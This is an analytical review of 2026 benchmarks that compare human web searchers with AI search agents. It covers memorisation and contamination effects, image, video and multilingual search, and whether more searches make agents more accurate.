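LiveBrowseComp recruited people who had not helped write its new questions. Each person worked on both BrowseComp questions and new ones, using web search only. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones.

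Nobody can calculate a margin of error for these rates without the number of questions. If people tried 100 of the new questions, the 95% Wilson interval for the 31% would be about 23% to 41%. If they tried all 335, the interval would be about 26% to 36%. The number of people matters too, as it did with MERRIN's five students.

The people tested were probably better than average at this kind of search. The annotators who wrote the questions had to solve at least two of ten BrowseComp questions to qualify. The researchers state that all annotators passed this screening, and that group may include the people in the human test.

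Solving these questions by hand takes a lot of paid time. An annotation company employed the annotators at about $9.60 an hour. If every unsolved question took exactly two hours, the failures alone would add this much time to each solved question:

0.69 × 2 hours / 0.31 ≈ 4.5 hours

That is about $43 per correct answer, not counting the time people spent on the questions they solved. The researchers report no times or costs for the agents, so an equivalent figure can't be calculated for them.

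### Answering without tools

Three experiments on older questions led the researchers to write new questions. In the first, they tested six models without any tools, giving each model four attempts per question. MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions right at least once. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored lowest, at 20.4%.

The models did as well or better on three other agent benchmarks. Kimi-K2.6 reached 62.0% on BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp, and Seed 2.0 reached 50.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert academic questions. The average over all models and benchmarks was 38.9%.

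Two models with similar final scores can depend on memory to very different degrees:

| Model | Without tools | Gain from tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 28.5 points | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.4% | 49.4 points | 69.8% |

Someone who saw only the last column would think that the two were about equally good at searching.

All of these figures are pass@4. On a single attempt, MiniMax's average without tools could be anywhere from 11.1% (if it answered each of those questions correctly only once in four attempts) to 44.5% (if it was right every time). The researchers calculated this average but published only pass@4 for the experiment. MiniMax's ordinary BrowseComp score of 60.4% is an average over four attempts, so subtracting 44.5% from it would not show how much search contributed.

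A right answer without tools can come from general knowledge or from having seen the question, and the experiment cannot separate the two. BrowseComp's questions and answers increasingly appear in papers, leaderboards and logs, according to *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026), and models may pick them up in training. The difference matters to somebody choosing between an agent and a human researcher, because only general knowledge also helps the agent with that person's own questions.

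### Searching when the evidence is gone

The second experiment needed a document collection the researchers could control, so they used *BrowseComp-Plus*, which replaces the open web with a fixed set of documents checked by people. It has 830 of the BrowseComp questions and 100,195 documents, according to *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026). Labels show which documents support each answer, which are irrelevant, and which look relevant but don't help.

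The researchers deleted every document that supported an answer and let the models search the rest. All six models scored lower than they had without search, again measured by pass@4.

| Model | No tools | Search without the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
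| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

The researchers conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses, and that fruitless searches lead them to abandon correct answers. They call this *intrinsic knowledge dependence*. In their view, a robust agent would keep a plausible answer even when its search finds no support for it.

Differences in the instructions could explain part of the drop. Without tools, the models were told to commit to an answer and, when uncertain, to make their "best educated guess". With search, most were told to cross-check sources and avoid "unsupported speculation", which may lead an agent to drop a correct guess it can't support. The researchers don't report how many failed runs ended in a wrong answer and how many in no answer. The quoted wording can't be the whole explanation, because the two Kimi models used a different search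 prompt and their scores fell just as sharply.

It is also debatable whether keeping the guess is the better behaviour. Finding no support for an answer after a thorough search is normally a reason to doubt it. Here the search failed only because the researchers had removed the evidence and left the misleading documents in place. Many users would prefer an agent that admits it found nothing to one that presents a guess as a finding. Repeating the closed-book test with the search instructions would show how much of the drop comes from their wording.

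Search still helps when the evidence is there. All six models in the first experiment did better with tools. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with a basic keyword search engine and 70.1% with a better search engine. The model's memory was the same both times, so the extra 14 points came from better search results.

### Where the queries come from

For the third experiment, the researchers traced where the key information in each query first appeared. They labelled the query "model-originated" if the information first appeared in the model's own reasoning and "retrieval-originated" if it first appeared in a search result.

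More than half of every model's queries were model-originated, and the share grew during the search, passing 60% in the later rounds. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* gives a figure of 70–80% for those rounds, based on the paper's chart. The growth is more telling than the overall share because an agent's first query has to come from the question or its own ideas, but after twenty pages of results it has plenty of other leads to follow.

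The researchers also measured how often a model used supporting evidence after a search returned it, counting evidence as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within three rounds. The rate was 24.7% for GLM-5.1, 30.8% for MiniMax M2.5, 31.5% for Kimi-K2.5 and 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2, so all four models left most of the evidence they retrieved unused in that time.

A model-originated query may interpret a clue rather than recall an answer. For example, if a question mentions a budgeting method in which every cycle starts from zero, a model that searches for "zero-based budgeting" has added a term of its own, but only by naming the method described. People often do this too. They might also start more than half of their searches from their own ideas, but nobody has traced human queries in the same way.

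### Questions about the last 90 days

To take memory out of the comparison, the LiveBrowseComp researchers started from events in six constantly updated databases covering world news, films and television, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. They discarded anything older than 90 days, anything widely reported and anything whose answer might still change. Annotators then wrote a question around each remaining event. At least one clue had to depend on a fact from the 90-day window, and three checkers tried to find older pages that could be used instead.

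One question grew out of an eight-minute documentary released in March 2026. It describes a film about diaspora and the search for home, with one person as both director and lead actor. One of its two production companies takes its name from zero-based budgeting. The answer is the title, *Where do I go from Here?*

Without tools, every model the researchers tested got less than 2% of these questions right. The next table gives the scores with search. The agents' scores are averages over four attempts.

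| Searcher | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | −28.9 |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | −35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | −27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | −27.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | −23.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | −13.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | −34.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | −30.7 |
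| People | 30% | 31% | +1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | −30.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | −30.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | −32.4 |

GPT-5.4 led people by 42 points on BrowseComp and by 12 points on the new questions. The number of new questions people tried isn't reported, so we can't tell whether the smaller lead could be due to chance. If they tried 100, the 95% interval for the lead would be about 1 to 22 points, but if they tried 50, it would include zero.

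The researchers selected the questions in a way that puts people at a disadvantage. Three people tried each candidate question, and the researchers discarded it if any of them solved it within 30 minutes. They had no such rule for questions that agents solved quickly. The 31% is therefore people's success rate on questions that three other people had failed to solve in half an hour. Human searchers would presumably have done better on the full set of candidates, but the agents might have too.

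None of the newest models has a published *LiveBrowseComp* score, and a new score would now be less meaningful. The questions are public and the facts in them are well over 90 days old, so a model trained since then may know them. *LiveBrowseComp* would need new questions to test GPT-6 Astra as it tested GPT-5.4. *EvoBrowseComp* (June 2026), a similar benchmark, uses software to write its 800 questions, so they are easier to replace. Leading models answered fewer than 50% of them correctly with web tools and fewer than 11% without.

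### How much of the drop is due to memory

The researchers attribute the agents' lower scores to being unable to rely on memory, because people found the two sets of questions equally hard. This is reasonable, and the near-zero scores without tools support it. But if memory were the only cause, the models that answered the most BrowseComp questions without tools should have lost the most points. MiniMax M2.5 answered about twice as many without tools as GLM 5.1, but its score fell slightly less. Across the six models in the evidence-removal table, the correlation between the score without tools and the size of the drop is only about 0.3.

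The agents' limited working space probably explains some of the rest. Each agent could hold 256,000 tokens of text and take 250 steps, after which it had to answer. Many search products get around this limit by summarising or deleting earlier results as the space fills up, which developers call context management. Anthropic's instructions for reproducing its published search scores include it. The researchers left context management out to keep the comparison between models simple.

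This lowered the agents' scores, though it is hard to tell by how much. The developers' own BrowseComp scores, as listed by Steel, are higher, at 82.7% rather than 72.1% for GPT-5.4, 85.9% rather than 67.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 79.3% rather than 68.0% for GLM 5.1. Those runs also differed in other ways, such as the tools and the amount of reasoning. Context management helps less when a model can hold more text. Kimi K3 scored 91.2% with context management and 90.4% without it when the model could hold a million tokens.

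The limit may have hurt the agents more on the new questions, since they needed longer searches there and would have run out of space more often. If so, some of GPT-5.4's 29-point drop would come from the test setup. With context management, the agents' lead over people on new questions might well be larger than 12 points.

Seed 2.0's drop of 35.8 points, the largest of all, is doubtful for another reason. Its BrowseComp score of 77.3% is identical to the one its developer, ByteDance, reports. This could be a coincidence, but the researchers may have copied the figure instead of running the model in their own setup. The two scores used to calculate the drop would then come from different setups.

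The new questions also still give memory some advantage, because only one clue has to be recent and knowledge of the others helps. A model that recognises zero-based budgeting has one less step to do than a person who has to look it up. In another question, the recent clue is a software vulnerability disclosed in 2026, but the answer is 2020, the year of an older vulnerability.

The researchers also conclude that BrowseComp rankings "no longer reliably predict performance" on fresh questions. That conclusion depends heavily on one model, DeepSeek v3.2, which ranked last of the 11 on BrowseComp and sixth on LiveBrowseComp. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.77 with this model and about 0.92 without it. BrowseComp exaggerates how well agents search for unfamiliar facts, but it still ranks most of them in roughly the right order.

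### What memory does to counts of effort

Memory also distorts comparisons of effort, because an agent that already suspects the answer may need only one or two searches to confirm it. On BrowseComp, agents finished a cluster of questions in very few rounds. On the new questions, this cluster largely disappeared and searches took longer.

An invented example shows how far an average can mislead. Suppose an agent has the right hunch on 40% of questions and confirms each one with 2 queries, but needs 30 queries for every other question. Its average is:

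0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 30 = 18.8 queries

A person who recognises none of the answers and needs 25 queries for each question would use more queries on average than the agent, even though the agent uses more than that person on every question it has to research.

A wrong hunch, by contrast, can lead an agent to send dozens of queries that a searcher without one would never have sent, if the agent keeps looking for support for it. The average number of queries therefore depends on how well the agent searches, how often it has a hunch, how often the hunch is right and how quickly it gives up on a wrong one.

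Researchers could deal with this by running the closed-book test first, then reporting effort separately for the questions the agent could not answer from memory. None of the studies that counted queries for both people and agents did this. In MERRIN, for instance, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average query count includes the roughly one in four questions it could answer without a search tool.

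## People and agents searching images, video and several languages

Three studies from 2026 tested people and agents on searches that go beyond English text. In February, people with PhD-level expertise beat the best agent by 29 points on questions about images, but a newer model had caught up by November. Native speakers and an agent were about equally accurate on very hard questions in Thai, Indonesian and Vietnamese. In a fixed collection of videos, agents often found a described scene sooner than contest experts but made many more wrong guesses.

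Unsuitable tools only partly explain why the agents in MERRIN relied so heavily on text. In these results, some agents leave image tools unused when they have them, and others find the right picture but misread it.

### Image questions in BrowseComp-V³

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote the 300 questions in *BrowseComp-V³*, each of which comes with one or more images and needs several further searches through pages and pictures. They wanted ordinary search tools to be able to reach the evidence, and criticised earlier benchmarks whose evidence was hidden in videos, so the test mainly uses still images.

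The human searchers used a standard browser for up to 30 minutes per question and could stop if they had no reliable answer by then. They answered 68.03% correctly. Their scores by subject are consistent with 204 correct answers out of 300, which suggests that they were tested on the whole benchmark. The 95% Wilson interval would then be about 63% to 73%. The researchers did not report how many queries people made, how many pages they visited or how long they took, so we can compare people and agents only on accuracy.

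The researchers tested models without tools, in their providers' own web services, and in OmniSeeker, an agent they built. OmniSeeker can search for text, read pages, search for images, find pages that show a given image, and crop an image to one part. It had at most 20 rounds per question.

| Model | No tools | OmniSeeker | Provider's own service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.0% | 36.0% | 39.1% |
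| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 9.0% | 33.7% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | – | 22.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.0% | 22.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 3.3% | 14.3% | – |

The question selection favours people. Human checkers repeated each recorded search path to confirm that it led to the answer. The researchers used leading models to remove questions that were too easy, but they did not remove questions that people found easy.

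The researchers also split each question into subgoals and measured the share completed. People completed 82.9%, GPT-5.2's service 66.1% and Gemini 3 Pro's 62.4%. If a correct answer always means that every subgoal is complete, the average on failed questions was about 47% for people, 44% for GPT-5.2 and 51% for Gemini. By this estimate, the agents completed about the same share of subgoals as people did when they failed, but they failed much more often.

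People's accuracy fell sharply as questions needed more search steps, and the models' fell more gradually. The researchers think models compensate on long searches by relying on memory, but they did not test this. Without tools, no model answered more than 12% of the questions.

In *VGR-Searcher*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on the same benchmark in November with a larger set of image tools. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 70.0%, which is practically level with people, who had led the earlier models. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 64.7% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 63.3%.

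Two things besides better searching may have helped the newer agents. The questions had been public for months, and Kimi answered 26.3% of them without tools, more than twice the best score in February. The newer agents could also search for longer, with DeepSeek averaging 40 rounds per question, twice OmniSeeker's maximum.

### What image search and cropping added

OmniSeeker raised the average accuracy of the nine models tested from 5.4% to 21.1%. But the researchers added all five tools at once, so this gain includes the effect of ordinary text search and page reading.

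*VisBrowse-Bench* provides a better estimate because it tested models with text tools alone before adding image search, reverse image search and cropping. The table shows results for five of the models on its 169 questions.

| Model | No tools | With text tools | With text and image tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23.7% | 38.5% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.5% | 37.9% | 39.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.8% | 26.0% | 28.4% |
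| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.5% | 20.7% | 26.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.5% | 17.2% | 20.7% |

Text tools added an average of 8.1 points and image tools another 2.9, although every question in the benchmark was designed to need visual evidence. GPT-5.2 gained 2.4 points from image tools, which amounts to four questions. Either the image tools were of little use or the models used them badly.

Results from agents trained to search for images suggest that the models are the limiting factor. *RACE* (2026) let such an agent call its image search tools as usual but replaced the results with a placeholder. The agent's accuracy on the same benchmark fell from 51.5% to 36.1%. The search results evidently helped an agent that knew how to get and use them.

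### Native speakers on questions in three languages

Native or near-native speakers wrote HyperBrowseComp's questions in 13 languages, using sources in the same languages. One German question starts with a video of a truck-driving game. The searcher has to identify the real street the game imitates, find a bank there and look up a figure in the bank's 2010 remuneration report.

Aji and colleagues gave people a random sample of 30 questions, ten each in Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. The participants were native speakers and top undergraduates, studying computer science for Thai and business for the other two languages. They could browse freely but not use AI assistants. The paper's description could mean that only one student answered the questions in each language, in which case differences between languages may be differences between students.

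Participants could give up on a question after an hour but did not have to, and they gave up on four. The table compares the participants with Gemini 3.7 Flash using Google's built-in search, the most accurate system in the study. The last two columns give its accuracy and time on all the questions in each language, not just the sample.

| Language | People | Median minutes | Mean minutes | Gemini, same questions | Gemini, all questions | Gemini's mean minutes |
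|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 6 of 10 | 34.7 | 40.2 | 3 of 10 | 23.1% | 32 |
| Thai | 3 of 10 | 60.3 | 159.7 | 3 of 10 | 20.5% | 16 |
| Vietnamese | 6 of 10 | 57.9 | 68.6 | 7 of 10 | 60.0% | 2 |
| Total | 15 of 30 | 54.6 | 89.5 | 13 of 30 | – | – |

People solved 15 of the questions and Gemini solved 13, a difference far too small to show who is better. Both solved the same eight questions, people alone solved another seven, and Gemini alone solved another five. A user who had both sets of answers and could tell which were right would have had 20 correct answers.

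As in *BrowseComp-V³*, the question selection worked against the agents. The researchers removed 77 of 500 candidate questions because models had answered them without internet access. They used seven models for this check, including Gemini 3.7 Flash. The question writers also made questions harder as they found weaknesses in current models. The researchers applied no similar filter for people.

The Thai times may be unreliable. The median is 60 minutes and the mean is 160, so the five longest attempts must have averaged more than four hours each. Some people may have searched for that long, or the clock may have kept running during breaks.

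People spent about three hours per correct answer, including time on questions they failed. Gemini took 58 minutes per correct answer across the full benchmark, but on Indonesian questions it took almost as long as people did. The researchers did not count people's queries or page visits.

Gemini's accuracy ranged from 13.2% in German to 60.0% in Vietnamese. Aji and colleagues did not standardise difficulty across languages, and the German web has plenty of text, so the range probably reflects the questions more than Gemini's command of the languages.

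### Results by type of evidence

The human results are not broken down by type of evidence, so it is unclear whether people did better with images or video. The researchers compared agents in three setups: built-in search; Exa, a search service that returns page text; and OWL, a team of agents with tools for viewing pages and analysing images, video, PDFs and audio. The table shows results for Gemini 3.7 Flash in all three setups. A question can count towards several rows.

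| Evidence needed | Questions | Built-in search | Exa | OWL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages only | 41 | 43.9% | 39.0% | 31.7% |
| Tables | 43 | 39.5% | 20.9% | 7.0% |
| Audio | 45 | 37.8% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| Video | 165 | 32.1% | 23.6% | 24.2% |
| PDFs, books and scans | 126 | 29.4% | 15.9% | 7.9% |
| Maps | 41 | 17.1% | 7.3% | 9.8% |
| Images | 78 | 16.7% | 7.7% | 10.3% |
| All questions | 423 | 31.7% | 22.2% | 17.7% |

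With built-in search, Gemini did about as well on video as on the benchmark overall. Still images and maps gave it much more trouble.

When Exa replaced Google's search, Gemini's correct answers fell only from 18 to 16 on ordinary web pages, but from 17 to six on audio questions and from 13 to six on image questions. The model was the same, so much of its success with other media depended on what the search tool returned. Aji and colleagues suggest that Gemini is adapted to Google Search and YouTube. The benefit may have come from transcripts and descriptions rather than from the recordings. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, improved from 19.4% to 28.5% on video questions when Exa replaced OpenAI's search, although it did slightly worse on audio.

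OWL had the most suitable tools but the lowest overall score. Technical failures ended 93 of its 423 runs, and all 93 counted as wrong. Even so, it got 12 audio questions right, against six for the same model with Exa. It made only 141 video queries in the whole test, fewer than the number of questions that needed video. It also made 77 calls to its image tools and 3,719 to a browser that works from screenshots. The low number of video queries may reflect failed searches as well as a tendency to rely on text, because an agent can only analyse a video it has found.

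### Agents against experts at the Video Browser Showdown

In the Video Browser Showdown contest, people use specialised software to find scenes in large video collections under time pressure. Jäckl, Vopálková and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Win the Video Browser Showdown?*, ran agents on 81 tasks from the 2024 to 2026 contests. They compared the results with the archived runs of each year's three best expert entries.

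The agents used Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, with its reasoning mode switched off. They searched with PraK, which won in 2026, under the contest's official time limits. Only the comparison with PraK's 2026 experts keeps the search software roughly constant, because the other experts used different systems or earlier versions.

In one type of task, the searcher has to find an exact scene from a written description and receives more hints as time passes. The agents solved 9 of 11 tasks in each of three runs. On eight of the nine tasks that both the agents and the experts solved, at least one agent run was faster than the fastest expert.

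Taking the fastest of three times on each side favours the side whose times vary more. Suppose every expert needs 60 seconds, while an agent needs 20 seconds on half of its runs and 180 on the other half. The agent is slower on average (100 seconds), and someone who runs it once has only an even chance of getting a faster result than the experts. Yet the fastest of three runs beats the experts on 87.5% of tasks (1 − 0.5³).

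The agents' times probably varied a lot, because they tended to guess early. They got 59 of their 86 submissions wrong, while the experts made 10 wrong submissions. The contest system told them immediately when a guess was wrong, so they could keep searching. A person with a real question usually isn't told this and might have accepted the first wrong scene.

Jäckl and colleagues found that 27 of the 59 errors came before the second hint. When they rechecked 28 early errors with all the hints available, the agent rejected 26 of them. Waiting would therefore have prevented many mistakes, but it would also have reduced the agents' lead in speed.

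The researchers also tried four settings for the number of results to inspect per query and reported the one with the best average time on these same tasks, which gives the agents a further advantage. Neither choice is likely to explain the whole result, since two equally fast and variable sides would each win about half the tasks.

In another type of task, which tests speed more strictly, the searcher sees a clip, finds the video it came from, and answers a question about the video. The agents got a written description instead of the clip. In the three runs with machine-written descriptions, they solved 11 or 12 of 16 tasks, compared with 12 to 14 for the experts. In each of these runs, the agent answered 7 or 8 questions correctly before any of the three experts did. With descriptions written by people, the agents solved 7 to 12 tasks, because some descriptions left out details needed to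 find the video. Even so, the timing favors the agents, because they received the description before the clock started.

The agents were also at a disadvantage because they worked from a written description of the clip, while people could watch the clip repeatedly. The researchers did not show the agents the clip because contest rules forbid using it as a search query. When the task was only to find the clip's source, the agents did almost as well as the experts in a varied collection. They did much worse than the experts in underwater footage, where many scenes look alike, and solved none of the tasks with surgical video. In 146 of 154 failed runs on those two collections, the right scene never appeared in the agent's results.

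Unlike web research, the contest uses a fixed collection of videos and offers no articles to read instead. The search system has already indexed frames from every video, so one query returns pictures to look at. On the open web, an agent first has to find out that a video exists and decide that it is worth watching.

### Whether agents neglect images and video by choice

MERRIN left this question open, although Gemini answered its questions more accurately once it had a tool for watching video. The contest results strengthen the case that the tools are at fault, since even a modest model could search video quickly in a system built for it. HyperBrowseComp reports that changing the search service can eliminate most of an agent's correct answers on audio and images while barely affecting its results on ordinary web pages.

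Other experiments show that some models often don't search for images even when they have the tools. *ModalSearcher* gave a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, an image search tool and 200 questions that called for new visual evidence. The model used the tool on only 37.9% of them. After training on searches that mix text and images, it used the tool on 93.4%, and its accuracy rose from 15.5% to 37.4%. The test questions came from the same production process as the training questions, but training also improved the model's results on *VisBrowse-Bench*, a benchmark by other researchers.

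Guo and colleagues' results for *BrowseComp-V³* separate the effects of tools and training more clearly. Tools raised the score of their small base model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 8.3% to 22.2%, and training raised it to 52.0% with the same tools. Some of the gain from training was in searching generally, because the trained model also did much better on text-only questions.

In *VisSearch-Bench* (2026), agents made between 41.5% and 69.2% of their calls to visual tools in the first fifth of the search. Some of this early use is sensible, since the questions include images that the agent needs to identify before it can do anything else.

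Some agents no longer neglect images. On *BrowseComp-V³*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 86 tool calls per question, including 31 to search for, open or enlarge images. But good tools don't guarantee good results. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 26.3% with the same tools that Kimi K3.1 Pro used to score 70.0%. On MMSearch, an older and easier image benchmark, the two were only seven points apart.

Some errors happen after the agent has found the right image or video. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that failures to locate or perceive visual details were the most common errors in the four models they examined. At the Video Browser Showdown, the agents failed four of the clip questions in every run that used machine-written descriptions. Each time, the agent had found the right video and inspected the scene with the answer, but did not recognise a small detail.

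## Does more searching make an agent more accurate?

Agents often send more queries than people do. In MERRIN they sent about three times as many, and the researchers described some of this as over-exploration. But a high query count alone doesn't show that the extra searches were wasted, because the agent might have been less accurate without them.

Studies that compare different agents find little connection between the number of searches and accuracy, but raising the search limit for a single model can make it much more accurate. In tests by OpenRouter, Claude Opus 5 answered 35.8% of BrowseComp questions correctly with one search turn and 89.0% with up to 25. Both results can be true because agents search longest on the questions they find hardest.

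### Six agents with the same search engine

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu and Zhu, August 2026) compared six open-weight agents on the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus. The benchmark's labelled documents made it possible to check whether each search returned anything useful. Each question has an average of 6.1 documents with relevant evidence, including 2.9 gold documents, which contain enough to work out the answer.

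All six agents used the same search engine, which returns five excerpts per query, and could open any document in full. They could take up to 128 turns or 150 minutes.

| Agent | Accuracy | Average searches | Gold documents found | Runs without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 20 | 78.7% | 9.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 27 | 78.2% | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 29 | 75.4% | 0.7% |
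| Qwen3.5-35B | 55.2% | 22 | 63.0% | 1.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 28 | 64.2% | 38.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 32 | 52.0% | 12.8% |

Of the six agents, the most accurate searched the least and the least accurate searched the most. The rank correlation between search turns and accuracy was −0.77, but with so few agents a correlation this large could still be due to chance. Accuracy was much more closely correlated with the share of evidence documents an agent had found by its 25th search (r = 0.99).

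GLM 5.1 also sent nearly two queries per turn, while gpt-oss-120b sent one. gpt-oss-120b took three times as many turns as GLM 5.1 but made only 1.6 times as many searches, so counting turns makes its disadvantage look larger.

Comparing agents on the same questions gives stronger evidence that finding the right documents matters. On 366 questions where some agents found a gold document and others did not, those that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time and the others 2.2%.

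When agents disagreed on a question, the ones that got it right had made 14 fewer searches on average. Differences in question difficulty can't explain this, but it is unclear whether searching more causes wrong answers, because agents also keep searching when they haven't found the answer. Liu and Zhu also interpret long searches partly as a symptom of failure.

### Evidence never found and evidence not used

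Liu and Zhu divide wrong answers into two types. In a "retrieval gap", the agent never found a gold document. In a "utilization gap", it found at least one but still answered incorrectly. More or better searches can fix retrieval gaps, while utilization gaps mostly require better reading, reasoning or checking.

Retrieval gaps made up 52% to 64% of errors for five of the agents, and 48% for Kimi K2.6. Kimi and DeepSeek V4 Pro had almost the same accuracy, but most of Kimi's errors were utilization gaps and most of DeepSeek's were retrieval gaps.

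The boundary between the two types is not entirely clear, because a gold document counts as found if it appears in the search results, even if the agent saw only an excerpt and never opened it. The agents opened 1.2 to 3.8 documents per question on average, so in some utilization gaps the agent may never have seen the decisive passage.

The researchers gave the evidence directly to GPT-4o to estimate how many questions were answerable with the right documents. It answered 87.5% correctly, compared with an average of 59.5% for the six agents. This 28-point difference reflects both better search and a different reader.

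Two of the researchers' examples show that the direction of a search can matter more than its length. In one, the agents had to name the official bird of a state described by several clues. GLM 5.1 misread a clue about a neighbouring country, settled on a state in India and answered with the Himalayan monal after 38 searches. Kimi K2.6 made 37 searches, checking one candidate state after another until it reached Idaho, whose bird is the mountain bluebird. On the other question, Kimi made 90 searches based on different guesses and failed, while GLM identified a key person and succeeded after 37.

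### Searches that find nothing new

Between 77.5% and 93.6% of the agents' searches led to no new evidence document. The agents tended to find useful documents early, and their first five searches turned up roughly half of the evidence they had found by the 25th. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (2026) similarly found that the number of new facts per tool call fell quickly over the first three calls.

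Failed runs were about two to three times as long as successful ones, and most of the extra searches found nothing new. Those searches may still have been necessary. Ruling out a wrong state helps the agent identify Idaho, even if the search returns no labelled document. An agent also can't know beforehand which search will succeed.

Liu and Zhu estimate that each agent would lose 8% to 14% of its correct answers if it stopped after 20 searches, which is a substantial loss, and 0.2% to 3% if it stopped after 40.

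The estimate assumes that an agent stopped after finding a gold document would still give the same answer, but the agent could need further searches to recognise or confirm that answer. *TAEC* (2026), a study of agents that search visual documents, warns that such a curve shows how early each system reached its accuracy, not what would happen under an imposed limit. An agent told its limit might also search differently and do better than the estimate.

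### The check on the open web

Liu and Zhu then tested four agents on 200 BrowseComp questions with live web search. They had no labelled documents, so they used a language model to judge whether each agent had gathered enough facts to answer.

Accuracy was only weakly correlated with the number of calls (r = 0.12) but strongly correlated with the share of questions with enough evidence (r = 0.99). GLM 5.1 scored 64.0% with about 65 calls per question, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 61.5% with 81. Tongyi DeepResearch scored 42.5% and Qwen3.5-35B scored 30.5%.

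Four agents are too few to establish that calls don't matter. An approximate 95% interval for a correlation r across n agents is:

tanh(artanh(r) ± 1.96 / √(n − 3))

With n = 4, the 95% confidence interval for r = 0.12 runs from −0.95 to 0.97, so almost any relationship is possible. For r = 0.99, the interval runs from 0.60 to nearly 1. GLM and DeepSeek also differ by only five questions out of 200.

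The correlation of 0.99 is not very surprising, because an agent that has gathered enough facts to answer a question will usually answer it correctly. It does not show whether the agents could have gathered those facts with fewer calls. Retrieval gaps accounted for 68% to 88% of the errors, so most failed runs ended without enough evidence.

### LongSearchEval and 1,600 search runs

*LongSearchEval*, published in October 2026, tested many more agents. It ran 16 models once on each of 100 tasks, 46 of them from Mind2Web 2. All models used the same tools, including a search tool that returns page titles and addresses but no excerpts. Another model judged how many of the required answer items were supported by the pages the agent cited, and the score is based on that number.

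Across the 16 models, the correlation between searches and score, calculated from the published averages, was about −0.23, too weak to distinguish from zero. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest score, 68.8 out of 100, and made the fewest searches, 9.5 per task. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the most, 22.0 per task, and scored 53.9, about the same as DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored 54.4 with 13.8 searches.

Across all 1,600 individual runs, none of the 11 recorded behaviours had a correlation above 0.14 with the score. The highest was for the number of web addresses in the final answer, which doesn't measure searching and may be linked to the score by design, since an answer without a supporting citation counts as wrong.

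With 1,600 runs, the weak correlations are not simply a result of too little data. But they still can't show that searching is useless.

### Why hard questions hide the benefit of searching

Suppose an agent answers 50 easy and 50 hard questions. It stops after 5 searches on the easy ones and continues to 30 on the hard ones.

| Questions | Searches made | Correct if stopped after 5 | Correct when the agent stops |
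|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 5 | 45 | 45 |
| 50 hard | 30 | 5 | 45 |

The agent answers 90% of questions correctly whether it makes 5 searches or 30, so the correlation between searches and accuracy is zero. But stopping every run after 5 searches would reduce the number of correct answers from 90 to 50.

The correlation can be negative even when extra searches help. If the agent got only 20 of the hard questions right after 30 searches, long runs would succeed 40% of the time and short runs 90%. The correlation would be about −0.52, even though the extra searches would have added 15 correct answers.

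Differences between models can also hide the benefit of more searching. A strong model may need fewer searches than a weak one, even though both would do worse if they had to stop earlier. To measure the effect of searching, researchers have to vary how much the agent searches while keeping the model and questions the same.

### Changing the limit for the same model

OpenRouter ran BrowseComp with limits of 1, 5 and 25 turns. The table shows three models with Perplexity's search engine and one, DeepSeek V4 Flash, with Parallel's. Each cell gives accuracy, cost per question and average generation time.

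| Model | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 35.8%, $0.14, 0.8 min | 66.5%, $0.51, 1.6 min | 89.0%, $0.99, 1.9 min |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.3%, $0.20, 2.1 min | 65.2%, $0.29, 1.7 min | 82.4%, $0.50, 1.9 min |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.7%, $0.017, 2.3 min | 57.0%, $0.037, 1.5 min | 74.0%, $0.099, 1.9 min |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.0%, $0.005, 2.1 min | 35.2%, $0.007, 2.0 min | 69.1%, $0.060, 2.6 min |

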